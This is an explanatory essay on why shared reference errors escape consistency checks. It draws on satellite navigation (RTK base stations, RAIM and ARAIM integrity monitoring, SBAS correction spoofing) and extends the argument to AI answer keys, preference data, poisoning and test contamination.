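# Errors in shared reference data: why agreement among users does not reveal them, in satellite navigation and in AI

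## What is a common-mode error, and why does comparing users not reveal it?

A common-mode error enters through a data source that many users share, and so affects them all in the same way. For example, excavators and graders on a large building site often take their positions from navigation satellites. A base station, which is a satellite receiver at a fixed point nearby, sends them extra data that improve their accuracy from metres to centimetres. If the person setting up the base station enters its coordinates one metre too far east, every machine's reported position will be about a metre east of its true position, and an excavator following the drawings will dig its trench a metre too far west. Comparing the machines with each other would not reveal the error, because any two that drive over the same peg would still agree on its position to within a couple of centimetres.

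The base station here is a shared reference, a source of data that many users take as correct and do not produce themselves. The person at the keyboard and the station that broadcasts the coordinates are upstream, meaning that they supply the reference, and the machines and people who use it are downstream. When the foreman compares the machines, he is making a consistency check, which tests whether several measurements or users agree with one another. An independent check is a test against information that did not pass through the shared reference. The foreman could make one by driving a single machine to an old survey mark whose coordinates came from another source.

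AI developers also depend on shared references. Many test their models on the same published sets of questions, or train them on the same records of human judgement, and a mistake in such a source reaches everyone who uses it. Satellite navigation is the easier case to start with, because we can write down exactly how a mistake in the shared data affects each user.

### How a satellite position comes to depend on a reference

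A global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or the European Galileo, lets a receiver compute its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Engineers call this distance a pseudorange because the receiver's clock is always slightly off, and each nanosecond of clock error changes the distance by about 30 cm. The clock error is the same in all the pseudoranges a receiver takes at one moment, so the receiver can solve for it along with its three coordinates. Solving for these four unknowns requires at least four satellites. With more than four, the receiver can also test whether all the measurements fit the computed position, as Stanford's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* explains.

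Other errors remain. Henning (2014), in *User Guidelines for Single Base Real Time GNSS Positioning*, a manual of the US National Geodetic Survey, estimates that the ionosphere typically changes a measured distance by 4 m, and that errors in the broadcast orbits and satellite clocks change it by 2.1 m each. With smaller sources included, the combined error is about 5 m. A base station observes the same satellites as the user at the same moment, through nearly the same air, so its measurements contain nearly the same errors. Subtracting one set of measurements from the other therefore removes most of the error.

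In real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), the method that reaches centimetres, the moving receiver is called the rover. Donahue, Wentzel and Berg (2012), in *Guidelines for RTK/RTN GNSS Surveying in Canada*, describe the procedure: the base sends its raw observations, and the rover combines them with its own to compute the vector from the base to itself. Under an open sky and within about 20 km, that vector is good to several centimetres or better. The rover then adds it to the coordinates of the base:

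reported position = base coordinates + measured vector

The subtraction that gives the vector removes the errors that the base and rover share. It cannot remove a mistake in the base coordinates, because the same coordinates are added to every rover's vector afterwards. Henning therefore warns that errors in the base setup bias every point measured from it, and that a rover can never be more accurate than its base.

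The displacement is nearly, but not exactly, the same for everyone, because the wrong coordinates also distort each vector slightly. Trimble's *Base station coordinates*, a help page from a maker of survey equipment, gives a distortion of up to one part per million for every 10 m of error in the base coordinates. An error of 1 m would thus change the length of a 10 km vector by a millimetre at most, which is too little to distinguish from the method's ordinary noise. Trimble's software compares the typed coordinates with the position the base receiver computes, but it warns the operator only when the two differ by more than 300 m.

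The accuracy figure on the rover's screen doesn't reveal the error either. It shows precision, which Henning defines as the ability to repeat a measurement within one system, rather than accuracy, which is the agreement of the result with an external standard. According to *DirtMate RTK*, Propeller Aero's help page for a positioning device on earthmoving machines, a device can display an accuracy of 0.05 feet (1.5 cm) while it is several feet off, if its corrections come in the wrong coordinate system.

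An error much like the one in the building-site example occurred in California in 2019. The California Real Time Network streams data from base stations across the state to surveyors, so they can work without a base of their own. According to an alert on the California Spatial Reference Center's *California Real Time Network (CRTN)* page, the server for northern California sent incorrect base coordinates from 16 January, when the operators moved it to another workstation, until 26 March. Anyone who had relied on the coordinates in those ten weeks was told to revisit their results.

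In *CRTN NorCal Misconfiguration*, a thread on a surveyors' forum, Frame (2019) describes how he found the fault. When he checked his work against marks with known positions, he kept "missing by a lot". At the station he used most, the error was about a metre horizontally and a foot in height. He says that detecting the error took no great skill, and that the hard part was pestering the maker of his equipment and the network until someone traced the cause, "as neither wanted to own it".

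Each faulty base station had its own error, which everybody who used that station shared. At another station nearby, Frame found a discrepancy too large to work out in his head, while a colleague who replied to him had used a third station and was out by only about 0.15 feet, or 5 cm. Two surveyors who measured the same mark from different stations could have noticed that their results disagreed and concluded that at least one station was wrong, but they would not have known which.

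### The arithmetic of agreement

Let θ be the true value of some quantity, such as the east coordinate of a peg, and let x_i be the value that user number i obtains. Then

x_i = θ + c + e_i

where c is the error that comes in through the shared reference, identical for all users, and e_i is the private error of user i: noise in one receiver, say, or a pole held slightly out of plumb. Assume that the private errors are independent of one another, average out to zero and have a standard deviation σ.

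A consistency check works with differences between users, and in any such difference the shared error cancels:

x_i − x_j = (θ + c + e_i) − (θ + c + e_j) = e_i − e_j

The same is true of any quantity computed from differences, including the spread of the results and the distance of the worst outlier from the middle. A rule that discards the users furthest from the rest will remove those with large private errors but leave c unchanged.

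Averaging does not remove the shared error c either. The average of n users' results is θ + c + ē, where ē is the average of their private errors. The standard deviation of ē is σ/√n, which shrinks as users join, but c stays the same.

Suppose 100 users have private errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared error of 5. The average of their results has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so someone who had only those results would conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the truth lies within about 0.2 of the average. It actually lies about 5 away, fifty times the apparent uncertainty. With 10,000 users, the apparent uncertainty falls to 0.01, but the average is still wrong by about 5. The typical total error is √(c² + σ²/n), where c is the shared error, σ is the standard deviation of the private errors and n is the number of users. This is 5.10 for a single user and 5.00 for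 the average of 100, so adding the other 99 users reduces the error by only 0.1 while creating much unwarranted confidence in the result.

No calculation on the users' results alone, however sophisticated, can reveal a shared error. If the truth is 20 and the shared error is 5, users obtain the same results with the same probabilities as they would if the truth were 25 and there were no shared error.

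A receiver can still solve for its clock error, even though that error also adds the same amount to every measurement. This is possible because a change of position lengthens the distance to some satellites and shortens the distance to others, while a clock error changes all the measured distances equally. Users' results can't be used to separate θ from c in this way, because both affect every result in the same way.

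Now add one measurement y from outside the reference, with an error f of its own, so that y = θ + f. The difference between the users' average and this measurement is

x̄ − y = c + ē − f

and c has survived the subtraction. If f also has a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would produce differences of about 1, and the shared error of 5 stands out clearly. A single measurement, no better than that of any one user, exposes what 10,000 users in agreement could not. All of this depends on where y came from. Had it passed through the same reference it would contain c as well, and the difference would again show only private errors.

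Surveyors' rules of practice fit this arithmetic. Henning calls redundancy the most important procedure and recommends measuring an important point twice, about four hours apart, so that the satellites are in different positions and their signals reflect off different surfaces. This reduces private errors, but a second measurement from the same base, with the same wrong coordinates, would repeat the shared error. For the strictest class of work, Henning asks for the repeat measurements to come from different bases. Henning also tells crews to visit points with known coordinates before, during and after each session, which provides an independent check if those coordinates did not come from the base being checked.

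Network operators can run a similar check on a larger scale. NOAA's *F. Tying a Real-Time Network to the NSRS*, guidance on linking such networks to the US national coordinate system, suggests taking rovers to selected permanent marks and comparing the measured positions with those in the national adjustment.

The common error c does not matter for some jobs. A crew laying out a car park needs the kerbs in the right place relative to one another, but it may not matter if the whole car park is shifted by a metre in the coordinate system. The colleague who replied to Frame was not greatly concerned for much the same reason, since most of his firm's projects ran from local control points. The error begins to cost money when someone combines the result with data from elsewhere, such as the position of a property boundary or a buried pipe.

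Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates this kind of empty check in section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he compares an attempt at confirmation to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its contents are true. The copies agree because they come off the same press. A different newspaper would be better evidence, unless its reporters had taken the story from the first.

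The image comes from a different argument, Wittgenstein's discussion of whether a person could have a language for purely private sensations, with only memory to fix what its words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, he questions not just whether the memory is reliable but whether there was ever anything definite to remember, since the memory has only itself for confirmation. The doubt about measurement is milder, because a surveyor's peg is in a definite place whatever the instruments show. But the principle Wittgenstein states a few lines before the image, in the same section, still applies: "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in Hauptli (2012), *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*).

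### What AI developers share

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test tasks for AI models. It comes with an answer key, which contains the correct answers or, for programming tasks, the automatic tests that a solution must pass. A developer runs a model on the tasks, counts how many answers match the key, and uses the score to compare the model with others or to decide whether it is good enough to release. Many developers rely on a few published sets because writing thousands of reliable questions is expensive and scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same questions.

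Suppose such a set has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95 per cent. If a hundred laboratories repeat the test on that model, they all get 95 per cent, so comparing their results does not reveal the errors in the key. In the notation above, θ is 100, c is −5 and the private errors are close to zero.

The analogy with the base station is imperfect because the size of the error depends on the model being tested. A model that reproduced all 50 mistakes in the faulty key would get full marks. The formula with a single c therefore describes repeated tests of one model well, but comparisons between different models only roughly.

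Developers use preference data for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a tactful letter. They show people, or increasingly another AI model, two or more answers to the same request and record which one is preferred. They use these records to train a reward model, which scores answers to requests, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The reward model can judge far more answers than any group of people could. If the people who made the records tended to prefer confident answers whether or not they were true, the reward model would probably do the same, and so would the AI systems trained with it. Two companies that used the same dataset could then compare their reward models and find that they agreed, even though both had this bias.

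AI systems also use shared references while they run, for instance when they look up a share price in a data feed or an article in an encyclopedia before answering.

### Accident, poisoning and contamination

The arithmetic is the same however c arose, but the remedy depends on the cause. The Californian coordinates went wrong by accident, and apparently so did some heights in the same network in 2026. That May, the California Spatial Reference Center changed the height of every station in one group by 6.5 cm, citing confusion over which point on the antenna the data referred to. In June it announced a fix for a height bias of the same size. Wrong entries in an answer key are usually accidents too. The remedy for an accident is to find and correct the mistake, after which users can recompute their results.

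Someone may also corrupt a reference on purpose. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses the term "data poisoning" for deliberately manipulating data in a way that changes how an application functions. The term here covers manipulation of the data an AI system learns from, the data it retrieves and the data developers use to test it.

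Satellite corrections face a comparable threat. Spanghero and Papadimitratos (2025), in *UnReference*, examined what happens to rovers when an attacker interferes with the satellite signals that their base station receives. All rovers connected to the station are affected equally, whatever path each follows. Encrypting and authenticating the link between base and rover does not prevent this, because these measures can show that a correction came from the right station and was not altered on the way, but not that it was correct. An attacker may also know which checks the users apply, whereas a misconfigured server's errors are not designed around those checks and are often as large as the ones Frame encountered.

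Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where test sets and discussions of them are also published. The answer key may be correct, but a model that has seen the questions before can answer from something like memory, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on new questions. If θ is performance on new questions, contamination adds a positive error c to the score. This error is common to all developers only in a loose sense, because each has its own training data and some will have taken in more of the test than others. Checking and correcting the answer key would neither reveal nor remove contamination, so the developer needs questions that the model has not seen.

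### Where the two fields have met before

The comparison between satellite navigation and AI joins two separate literatures, one on the integrity of navigation signals and one on the safety and evaluation of AI models. Some papers have already applied navigation methods to AI. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts the receiver's test of spare measurements to a neural network that helps an aircraft land by locating points in a camera image. The image points take the place of satellites, and the monitor raises an alert when the network's predictions are geometrically inconsistent. The method works particularly well when one or more points are badly wrong. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) also borrows the protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability.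 Both papers deal with the outputs of a vision system in operation, and neither considers many developers relying on one dataset.

The idea of common-mode failure came to AI separately, from safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) applies it to general-purpose models and names training data as the most obvious concern, since two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The concern also applies to safeguards, because a safeguard adapted from the model it is meant to guard may share that model's weaknesses.

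*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines a related problem in methods for making AI systems safe. Developers hope that combining several imperfect methods will protect better than any one alone, but this requires that the methods not all fail under the same conditions. The paper tentatively concludes that the methods share many failure conditions, although they differ enough for some combinations to be more promising than others.

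## What does a satellite receiver's integrity check catch, and what does it assume?

A satellite receiver can run its own consistency check, which compares satellites with one another instead of comparing users. Engineers call it receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), and aircraft have used it for horizontal navigation since 1993, according to the EU-U.S. ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015). RAIM is good at catching one faulty satellite among many sound ones. It can fail completely when the same fault affects all the satellites, so engineers must assume this almost never happens.

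### From spare measurements to an alarm

With only four satellites, a receiver can find values for its four unknowns that fit the measurements exactly, however wrong they are. With a fifth satellite, an exact fit is generally impossible because every measurement contains some noise, so the receiver computes the least-squares solution, which minimizes the sum of the squared misfits. The misfit that remains for each satellite is its residual.

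Small residuals are expected. To decide whether they are too large, the receiver squares each one, divides it by the variance of that measurement's expected noise, and adds up the results. If there is no fault and the noise follows a normal distribution, this sum follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends only on the number of spare measurements (satellites minus unknowns). Designers can so calculate a threshold that the sum would exceed because of noise alone only once in, say, 100,000 tests. The receiver raises an alarm when the sum is above the threshold.

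The receiver may then try to exclude the faulty satellite by leaving out one satellite at a time and repeating the fit. If the remaining measurements agree only when one particular satellite is missing, the receiver computes its position without that satellite.

A receiver needs at least five satellites to detect a fault and at least six to exclude the faulty satellite, according to a briefing by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2009). With only five, leaving out any one leaves four, and four always fit exactly, so the receiver cannot tell which satellite is faulty. A barometric altimeter reduces both numbers by one because it measures height separately. Even with enough satellites, success depends on where they are in the sky, as the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) points out.

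The threshold is a compromise because a lower one catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms, which during a landing are a nuisance and sometimes a hazard. For landing approaches with vertical guidance, the chance of losing the service from all causes combined must stay below 8 in a million in any 15 seconds, according to *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter. Designers have assumed that the receiver's own alarms may account for half of that chance.

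A fault makes large sums more likely, but noise alone can produce sums of the same size, so passing the test does not prove there is no fault. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, which applies the method to camera images, stresses this point. An error of a few metres on one satellite can easily leave the sum below the threshold.

### A clock at a known position

The arithmetic is easiest in a receiver used only as a clock. Its antenna stays at a point with known coordinates, so its clock error is the only unknown, and each satellite gives a direct reading of it. The least-squares solution is then the mean of the readings.

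Suppose that the clock is exactly right, so every reading should be 0 nanoseconds, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 5 but, for simplicity, happens to be zero at this moment. One of five satellites has a fault, and the readings are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50. Their mean is 10, so the residuals are −10 for each of the four working satellites and +40 for the faulty one. The squares add up to 2,000, and dividing by the noise variance of 25 gives 80. With four spare measurements, noise alone would produce a sum above 28.5 only once in 100,000 tests, so the receiver raises the alarm.

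Exclusion works here too. Without the faulty satellite, the four remaining readings are all 0, so they agree perfectly. If the receiver leaves out a sound satellite instead, the remaining readings are 0, 0, 0 and 50, and the sum is still 75.

If all five satellites have the same fault, the readings are 50, 50, 50, 50 and 50. The mean is 50 and every residual is zero, so the test passes even though the receiver's time is wrong by 50 nanoseconds.

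If four satellites read 50 and only one reads 0, the mean is 40 and the residuals are +10 four times and −40. Their absolute values add up to 80, as they did with one faulty satellite, and the alarm goes off again. But the readings agree only after the receiver drops the satellite that reads 0, which is the correct one. The error then grows from 40 to 50 and the alarm stops. Exclusion is in effect a majority vote, so it helps only if most of the satellites are correct. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, by Joerger and Pervan, describes how exclusion generally makes interruptions less likely but raises the risk of an undetected error.

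### Which errors leave no residual

The same thing can happen when the receiver also has to find its position. Near an approximate position, we can write the measurements as

y = Gx + b + e

where y is the list of measurements, x contains the unknown position and clock error, b contains the errors caused by faults, and e is the noise. The matrix G describes how much each measurement changes when the position or clock error changes, and it depends on the directions of the satellites. If all the measurements have the same amount of noise, the least-squares solution is

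x̂ = Sy, with S = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀ

Since SG is the identity matrix I, the solution and its residuals r are

x̂ = x + Sb + Se

r = y − Gx̂ = (I − GS)(b + e)

Suppose that the fault has the same form as a genuine change in x, so that b = Gd for some list of numbers d. Then Sb = d, and (I − GS)Gd = Gd − Gd = 0, which gives

x̂ = x + d + Se

r = (I − GS)e

The fault moves the answer by d but leaves the residuals unchanged. No other test on the same measurements would detect it, since a receiver at x + d with no fault would have obtained the same measurements. In the clock example, G is a column of five ones, so an error goes undetected if it is the same for every satellite.

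We can split any fault b into a part of the form Gd, which moves the answer, and a remainder, which shows up in the residuals. With 12 satellites and 4 unknowns, the faults that leave no residual fill 4 of the 12 dimensions. Unrelated errors on several satellites would almost certainly have a substantial part in the other 8. Adding satellites makes it less likely that such errors will leave little residual, but there are always 4 dimensions in which an error of any size goes unnoticed.

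Mistakes about the Earth's orientation can produce errors of exactly this form. GPS operators compute the satellites' orbits in a frame that does not turn with the Earth, then use predictions of the Earth's rotation to convert them into positions relative to the ground. If a wrong prediction turns all the orbits about the Earth's axis by a ten-thousandth of a degree, a receiver on the equator will compute a position turned by the same angle, about 11 metres from where it really is. Every measurement still fits, because turning the satellites' positions and the receiver's position together does not change the distances between them.

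### A list of possible faults

Existing RAIM was designed for GPS alone and protects against one faulty satellite at a time. Several constellations (groups of satellites that are each operated by one ground system, such as GPS or Galileo) are now in operation. A receiver may have up to thirty satellites in view, and the chance of two or more unrelated faults at once is no longer negligible. Engineers have therefore developed advanced RAIM, or ARAIM, which is also meant to guide aircraft vertically. ARAIM was not yet in use in October 2025, when the FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis Report* (2025) said it "will be used" in flight.

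ARAIM starts from an explicit list of fault hypotheses: satellite 1 is faulty, satellites 1 and 2 are both faulty, and so on. A message from the ground supplies the probability of each basic fault. For each hypothesis, the receiver computes a solution without the suspect satellites and compares it with the full solution, which uses all the satellites. Faulty satellites pull the full solution away from the one that omits them. In the clock example, the full solution is 10 and the solution without the faulty satellite is 0. If the overall chance of a false alarm is again one in 100,000, the threshold for this difference is 5.3, so the receiver raises the alarm. Leaving out a sound satellite gives 12.5, which differs from the full solution by only 2.5.

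The list of fault hypotheses a receiver must check can become long. In an example from Inside GNSS's *Are RAIM and Advanced RAIM useful for applications*, a vehicle has 16 satellites in view, and each has a 0.001 chance of a large error because its signal has bounced off a building. If the errors are independent, the chance that two particular satellites both have one is 0.001², or one in a million. That is still too high to ignore, so the receiver must check 16 single satellites and 120 pairs, 136 hypotheses in all, typically once a second. Paired errors would be more likely if the errors tended to occur together. Grouping the satellites into four clusters would reduce the list to four hypotheses, but the receiver could no longer tell which satellite in a cluster was at fault, and its error bounds would grow.

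The number of fault hypotheses a receiver must check depends heavily on the assumed fault rate. For 20 satellites in view, the EU-U.S. ARAIM Technical Subgroup counts 20 hypotheses if each satellite is faulty with probability 10⁻⁵, 180 at 10⁻⁴ and possibly more than a thousand at 10⁻³.

If every comparison passes, the receiver computes a protection level, its bound on the position error. For the landing approaches that ARAIM is meant to support, the limits are 35 metres for vertical error and 40 metres for horizontal error. The error may exceed either limit without a warning within six seconds in at most 2 approaches in 10 million. If the protection level is larger than these limits, the pilot cannot use the approach.

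For a single coordinate, the protection level PL is the solution of this equation from *Advanced RAIM*:

2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = P

Here P is the permitted risk, and Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. The first term covers the fault-free case, where the full solution has standard deviation σ₀. The sum runs over the fault hypotheses. Hypothesis k has probability pₖ, the solution that omits the satellites it assumes are faulty has standard deviation σₖ, and Tₖ is the threshold for comparing that solution with the full one.

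If hypothesis k is true, the solution without the suspect satellites is fault-free. The full solution passed the comparison, so it lies within Tₖ of the fault-free one. Its error can therefore exceed PL only if the fault-free solution is wrong by more than PL − Tₖ. The probability of that depends only on ordinary noise, so the bound given by the sum holds for a fault of any size in the suspect satellites.

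In the clock example, suppose that each satellite is faulty with probability 10⁻⁵, that at most one is faulty at a time, and that the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷. The protection level is then 12.6 nanoseconds. With a fault probability of 10⁻³, it rises to 15.6 nanoseconds, and the receiver would also have to consider pairs of faulty satellites. When all five satellites read 50 nanoseconds, the true error is 50 nanoseconds, but every comparison passes and the protection level is still 12.6 because its equation does not include the measurements. The calculation is correct for the fault hypotheses it covers, but they do not include a fault in all five satellites.

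### How rare are shared faults?

A longer list of fault hypotheses does not solve this on its own. If the hypothesis is that all the satellites are faulty, none are left for computing the second solution. The designer can only subtract the probability of such a fault from the permitted risk, which works only if some permitted risk is left over. Existing RAIM receivers treat the probability of a constellation-wide fault as zero.

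The operators of the constellations have published commitments about these probabilities. Walter, Wang and Blanch, in *Limiting the Potential Impact of SBAS Spoofing*, compare them:

| Constellation | A given satellite is faulty | One cause makes several satellites faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPS (United States) | 1×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁸ |
| Galileo (European Union) | 3×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| GLONASS (Russia) | 1×10⁻⁴ | 1×10⁻⁴ |
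| BeiDou (China) | 1×10⁻⁵ | 6×10⁻⁵ |

The U.S. Government's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020) defines the GPS figures as fractions of time. A GPS satellite counts as faulty when its contribution to the distance error exceeds 4.42 times the accuracy it broadcasts, usually 10.6 metres, and users get no timely alert. The definition assumes an alert comes after an hour on average. A receiver can handle only a limited number of faults at once, so someone on the ground has to find and flag each one before others accumulate.

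If Galileo's satellites failed independently, two particular satellites would be faulty together about a billionth of the time. Galileo's committed limit for faults with a common cause is some 200,000 times higher, at nearly two hours a year. A receiver that used Galileo alone therefore could not meet a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷, whatever tests it ran on the measurements. With GPS alone, constellation-wide faults would account for only a tenth of that permitted risk.

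The GPS figure of 10⁻⁸ is therefore valuable, but very hard to verify. It amounts to one hour-long fault in about 11,400 years, according to Inside GNSS's *How can the parameters given in the most recent GPS Standard Positioning*, and the record is far shorter. Walter and colleagues count nine GPS faults from 2008 to 2025, where the commitment on single satellites would have allowed more than fifty. No two occurred at the same time. While one satellite had its largest errors, the second-worst satellite was never off by more than 5.64 metres. For Galileo, they find five faults from 2020 to 2025, the largest of 540 metres, and again none were simultaneous.

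This is good evidence that individual satellites are reliable, but weaker evidence about shared faults. If shared faults occurred at random in GPS once every six years on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in eighteen years. If each lasted an hour, they would be present about 2×10⁻⁵ of the time, roughly two thousand times the committed limit. Confidence that GPS meets that limit has to come mostly from knowledge of how the operators build and run the system.

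The largest of the nine GPS faults, on 17 June 2012, shows RAIM working as designed. One satellite broadcast wrong orbit data for 26.5 minutes, causing a distance error of up to 448 metres, while its signal marked it as healthy and accurate to 2.4 metres. The official notice to users went out the following evening. In the FAA's *PRN 19 Ephemeris Update Anomaly on 17 June 2012* (2012), engineers ran measurements from a station in Gander, Newfoundland, through two versions of the RAIM test. The newer version excluded the satellite throughout, and the horizontal position error never exceeded 3.1 metres.

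Older receivers assume more noise because they still allow for a deliberate degradation of the civilian signal, which the United States has since ended. Their version of the test excluded the satellite at first but readmitted it for its last seven minutes in view, when its error had become small compared with the assumed noise. The position error then reached 35.5 metres, still within the protection level of 156.6 metres.

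The EU-U.S. ARAIM Technical Subgroup attributes the fault to wrong data about the Earth's orientation, which is used to calculate the orbits of all the satellites. Only one satellite was faulty that day, but the same kind of mistake could have affected many. Such a mistake may have caused the GLONASS failure in April 2014, when most of the constellation was faulty at once. According to the Subgroup, shared faults could also come from wrong physical constants in the software, design flaws, operators' mistakes or malfunctions on the ground.

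Some shared faults do leave residuals. In both GPS and GLONASS, some satellites have at times received a new estimate of the system's time while others were still using the old one. Measurements from the two groups disagree, but a receiver that trusts the majority may trust the wrong group.

A second constellation offers a better check, because a different organisation runs it from a different ground system. If GPS and Galileo each give a consistent position but the two positions are far apart, at least one constellation must be wrong, though we can't tell which from the comparison alone. If the committed fault rates are right, the fault is 20,000 times more likely to be in Galileo than in GPS. ARAIM neglects the possibility that both constellations fail together.

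This protection can make guidance available less often, because the receiver must be able to compute a good position from either constellation alone. The Subgroup simulated vertical guidance for landings with GPS and Galileo, each one satellite short of its basic 24. When the probability of a constellation-wide fault was 10⁻⁸, guidance was available at least 99.5 per cent of the time everywhere between 70° north and 70° south. When the probability was 10⁻⁴, guidance was available that often in only 81 per cent of that area.

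The count of nine faults also leaves out errors in data that receivers do not use to compute a position. On 25 and 26 January 2016, fifteen GPS satellites broadcast the same wrong value for the offset between GPS time and UTC, the world's civil time standard. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, report that the error was about 13 microseconds, more than a hundred times the stated tolerance, and that it affected many users who needed precise time. The error did not affect positions, and RAIM could not have detected it, because RAIM tests the measured distances to satellites and the receiver applies this offset only after it has solved for GPS time.

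Many receivers nevertheless rejected the bad value. Its reference date was in May 2014, so any receiver that enforced the specified validity period could detect that it was out of date. Users everywhere also had at least one satellite in view with a correct value. Kovach and colleagues propose that receivers choose the value with the most suitable date, but acknowledge that this would not guard against a wrong value with a plausible date.

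### Why these rates say nothing about an adversary

The published fault rates describe accidents. Satellite clocks break down independently, so multiplying two small probabilities gives a fair estimate of how often two will fail together. This does not work for attacks, because someone who can alter several measurements may alter them together, and may choose a time when it matters. Eighteen years without a simultaneous fault are evidence about the operators' equipment and procedures, but not about how many people want to deceive a receiver or are able to.

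The operators' commitments also cover only signals from their own satellites. GPS could meet all of them while a receiver was processing signals from another source. Walter and colleagues therefore state that the protection levels bound the errors "under non-adversarial conditions".

The integrity check would test an attack on a single satellite's signal in the same way as an accidental fault, and would raise the alarm if the error were large enough. ARAIM's bound allows for errors of any size in the satellites it treats as possibly faulty. But ARAIM uses published fault rates to decide which combinations of satellites to check, and an attack need not follow those rates. A designer could add the hypothesis that every signal is false, but no record exists for estimating its probability, and no satellite would be left to test it against.

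## Why does a wrong correction pass receivers' checks, and what does catch it?

A correction stream can carry one mistake to every receiver that uses it, even when all the satellites are working properly. The receiver applies the corrections before it computes a position, so RAIM, its consistency test, runs on measurements that already contain the mistake. If the wrong corrections change the measurements as a change of position would, the measurements stay consistent and the test passes. Catching such an error requires information from outside the stream, such as a position computed without corrections or the time from an atomic clock.

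### What the streams contain, and why receivers accept it

Aircraft get corrections mainly from satellite-based augmentation systems (SBAS). In the American system, WAAS, widely dispersed reference stations measure the GPS signals and forward the data to central processing sites, according to the FAA's *WAAS Terms and Definitions*. These sites compute the corrections, and geostationary satellites broadcast them across the continent. *SBAS Authentication SARPs*, a draft standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), lists what an SBAS may send, including corrections to the satellites' orbits and clocks, the ionospheric delay, each satellite's health, and data from which a receiver can bound the remaining errors. All of this has to fit into one 250-bit message per second.

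A ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) does the same job around a single airport. Several receivers at known points supply the measurements, and a VHF radio transmitter sends the corrections to approaching aircraft. An RTK base station instead sends its raw observations and its coordinates, and the rover does the rest of the calculation. The station's stream has no certified error bounds.

SBAS is so useful to aviation because of its bounds. Where coverage is good, an SBAS receiver has a vertical protection level below 50 m. A receiver that relies on RAIM with single-frequency GPS may get a vertical bound of several hundred metres, which is too large for a landing. RAIM also needs spare satellites. According to Inside GNSS's *Are RAIM and Advanced RAIM useful for applications*, aviation standards encourage SBAS and GBAS users to run RAIM when it is available but do not require it.

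Walter and colleagues write that avionics "completely trust" what an SBAS sends. The providers generate the data by trusted processes, and the signals are certified for uses on which lives depend. Few of the engineers who designed these systems saw a significant threat in spoofing, the transmission of false signals that a receiver takes for genuine ones.

The corrections and the error bounds arrive in the same message, so if the message is false, the receiver may compute a position far from the true one and a very small protection level around it. The message format also allows large errors, because it dates from when the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and an SBAS had to be able to correct errors of hundreds of metres. False corrections could change a measured distance by about 650 m on L1, the older of the two SBAS frequencies, and by about 250 m on the newer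 L5. Walter and colleagues calculate that the resulting position errors could reach 32 km on L1 and 6 km on L5 in the worst cases.

### Which comparisons a wrong correction defeats

Suppose a correction stream adds 50 nanoseconds to all five correct readings of 0 in the earlier example of a receiver used only as a clock. RAIM raises no alarm, just as when all five satellites had the same fault. A second receiver using the same stream also shows 50, so comparing the two receivers doesn't reveal the error. But if either receiver also computes the time without the corrections, it gets 0, and the 50-nanosecond difference reveals the error.

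Comparing measurements from different satellites within one receiver helps when only one or two corrections are wrong, because the affected measurements disagree with the rest. Comparing receivers helps when one of them has a fault of its own. Two aircraft a thousand kilometres apart might have different position errors from the same bad corrections, since they use different satellites. But comparing their computed positions would not reveal this, because neither aircraft has the other's true position to check against.

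Comparing the corrected position with an uncorrected one can reveal a wrong correction because only the corrected position contains the error. But a receiver without corrections is typically off by several metres, so a single reading would not have revealed the error of about a metre in the Californian network in 2019, though it would immediately reveal an error of 100 m.

Many vehicles also carry motion sensors, but these may not help. Walter and colleagues note that false corrections can displace the position without affecting the velocity or acceleration the receiver derives from GPS. If the receiver places a car 200 m too far east while it drives north at 50 km/h, the receiver still shows the correct speed and direction, which match the readings from the wheel sensors and accelerometers. A sensor that measures some part of the position itself is more useful. A barometric altimeter, for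 example, measures height without using the corrections.

### When users do notice

Bad corrections often have effects that an operator can see, especially in RTK. The method achieves centimetre accuracy by working out whole numbers of wavelengths, each about 19 cm long on the main GPS frequency. The rover reports a "fixed" solution only if its measurements and those of the base closely fit whole numbers. Disturbed measurements from the base tend to worsen the fit, and the operator then sees a less accurate solution on the screen, or none.

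Spanghero and Papadimitratos found this repeatedly in laboratory tests of interference at a base station. In one test, the rover's positions became less accurate and then stopped. Until they stopped, the typical horizontal error was more than 50 m. In another test, the height was wrong by as much as 250 m, which could make a drone crash. In both tests, the rover recovered almost as soon as the interference stopped. When the interference affected only GPS signals, a rover that used Galileo data from its base was almost unaffected.

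The most serious failure was much harder to see because, with interference on both constellations, the rover continued to report a valid corrected solution when its reported position was several hundred metres from the true one. The error outlasted the interference because the base station was slow to return to correct measurements. A commercial receiver had a better fallback than the open-source software used in the other tests. Whenever it could not reach an RTK solution, it discarded the corrections and reported its own uncorrected position, but its error still reached 70 m at times.

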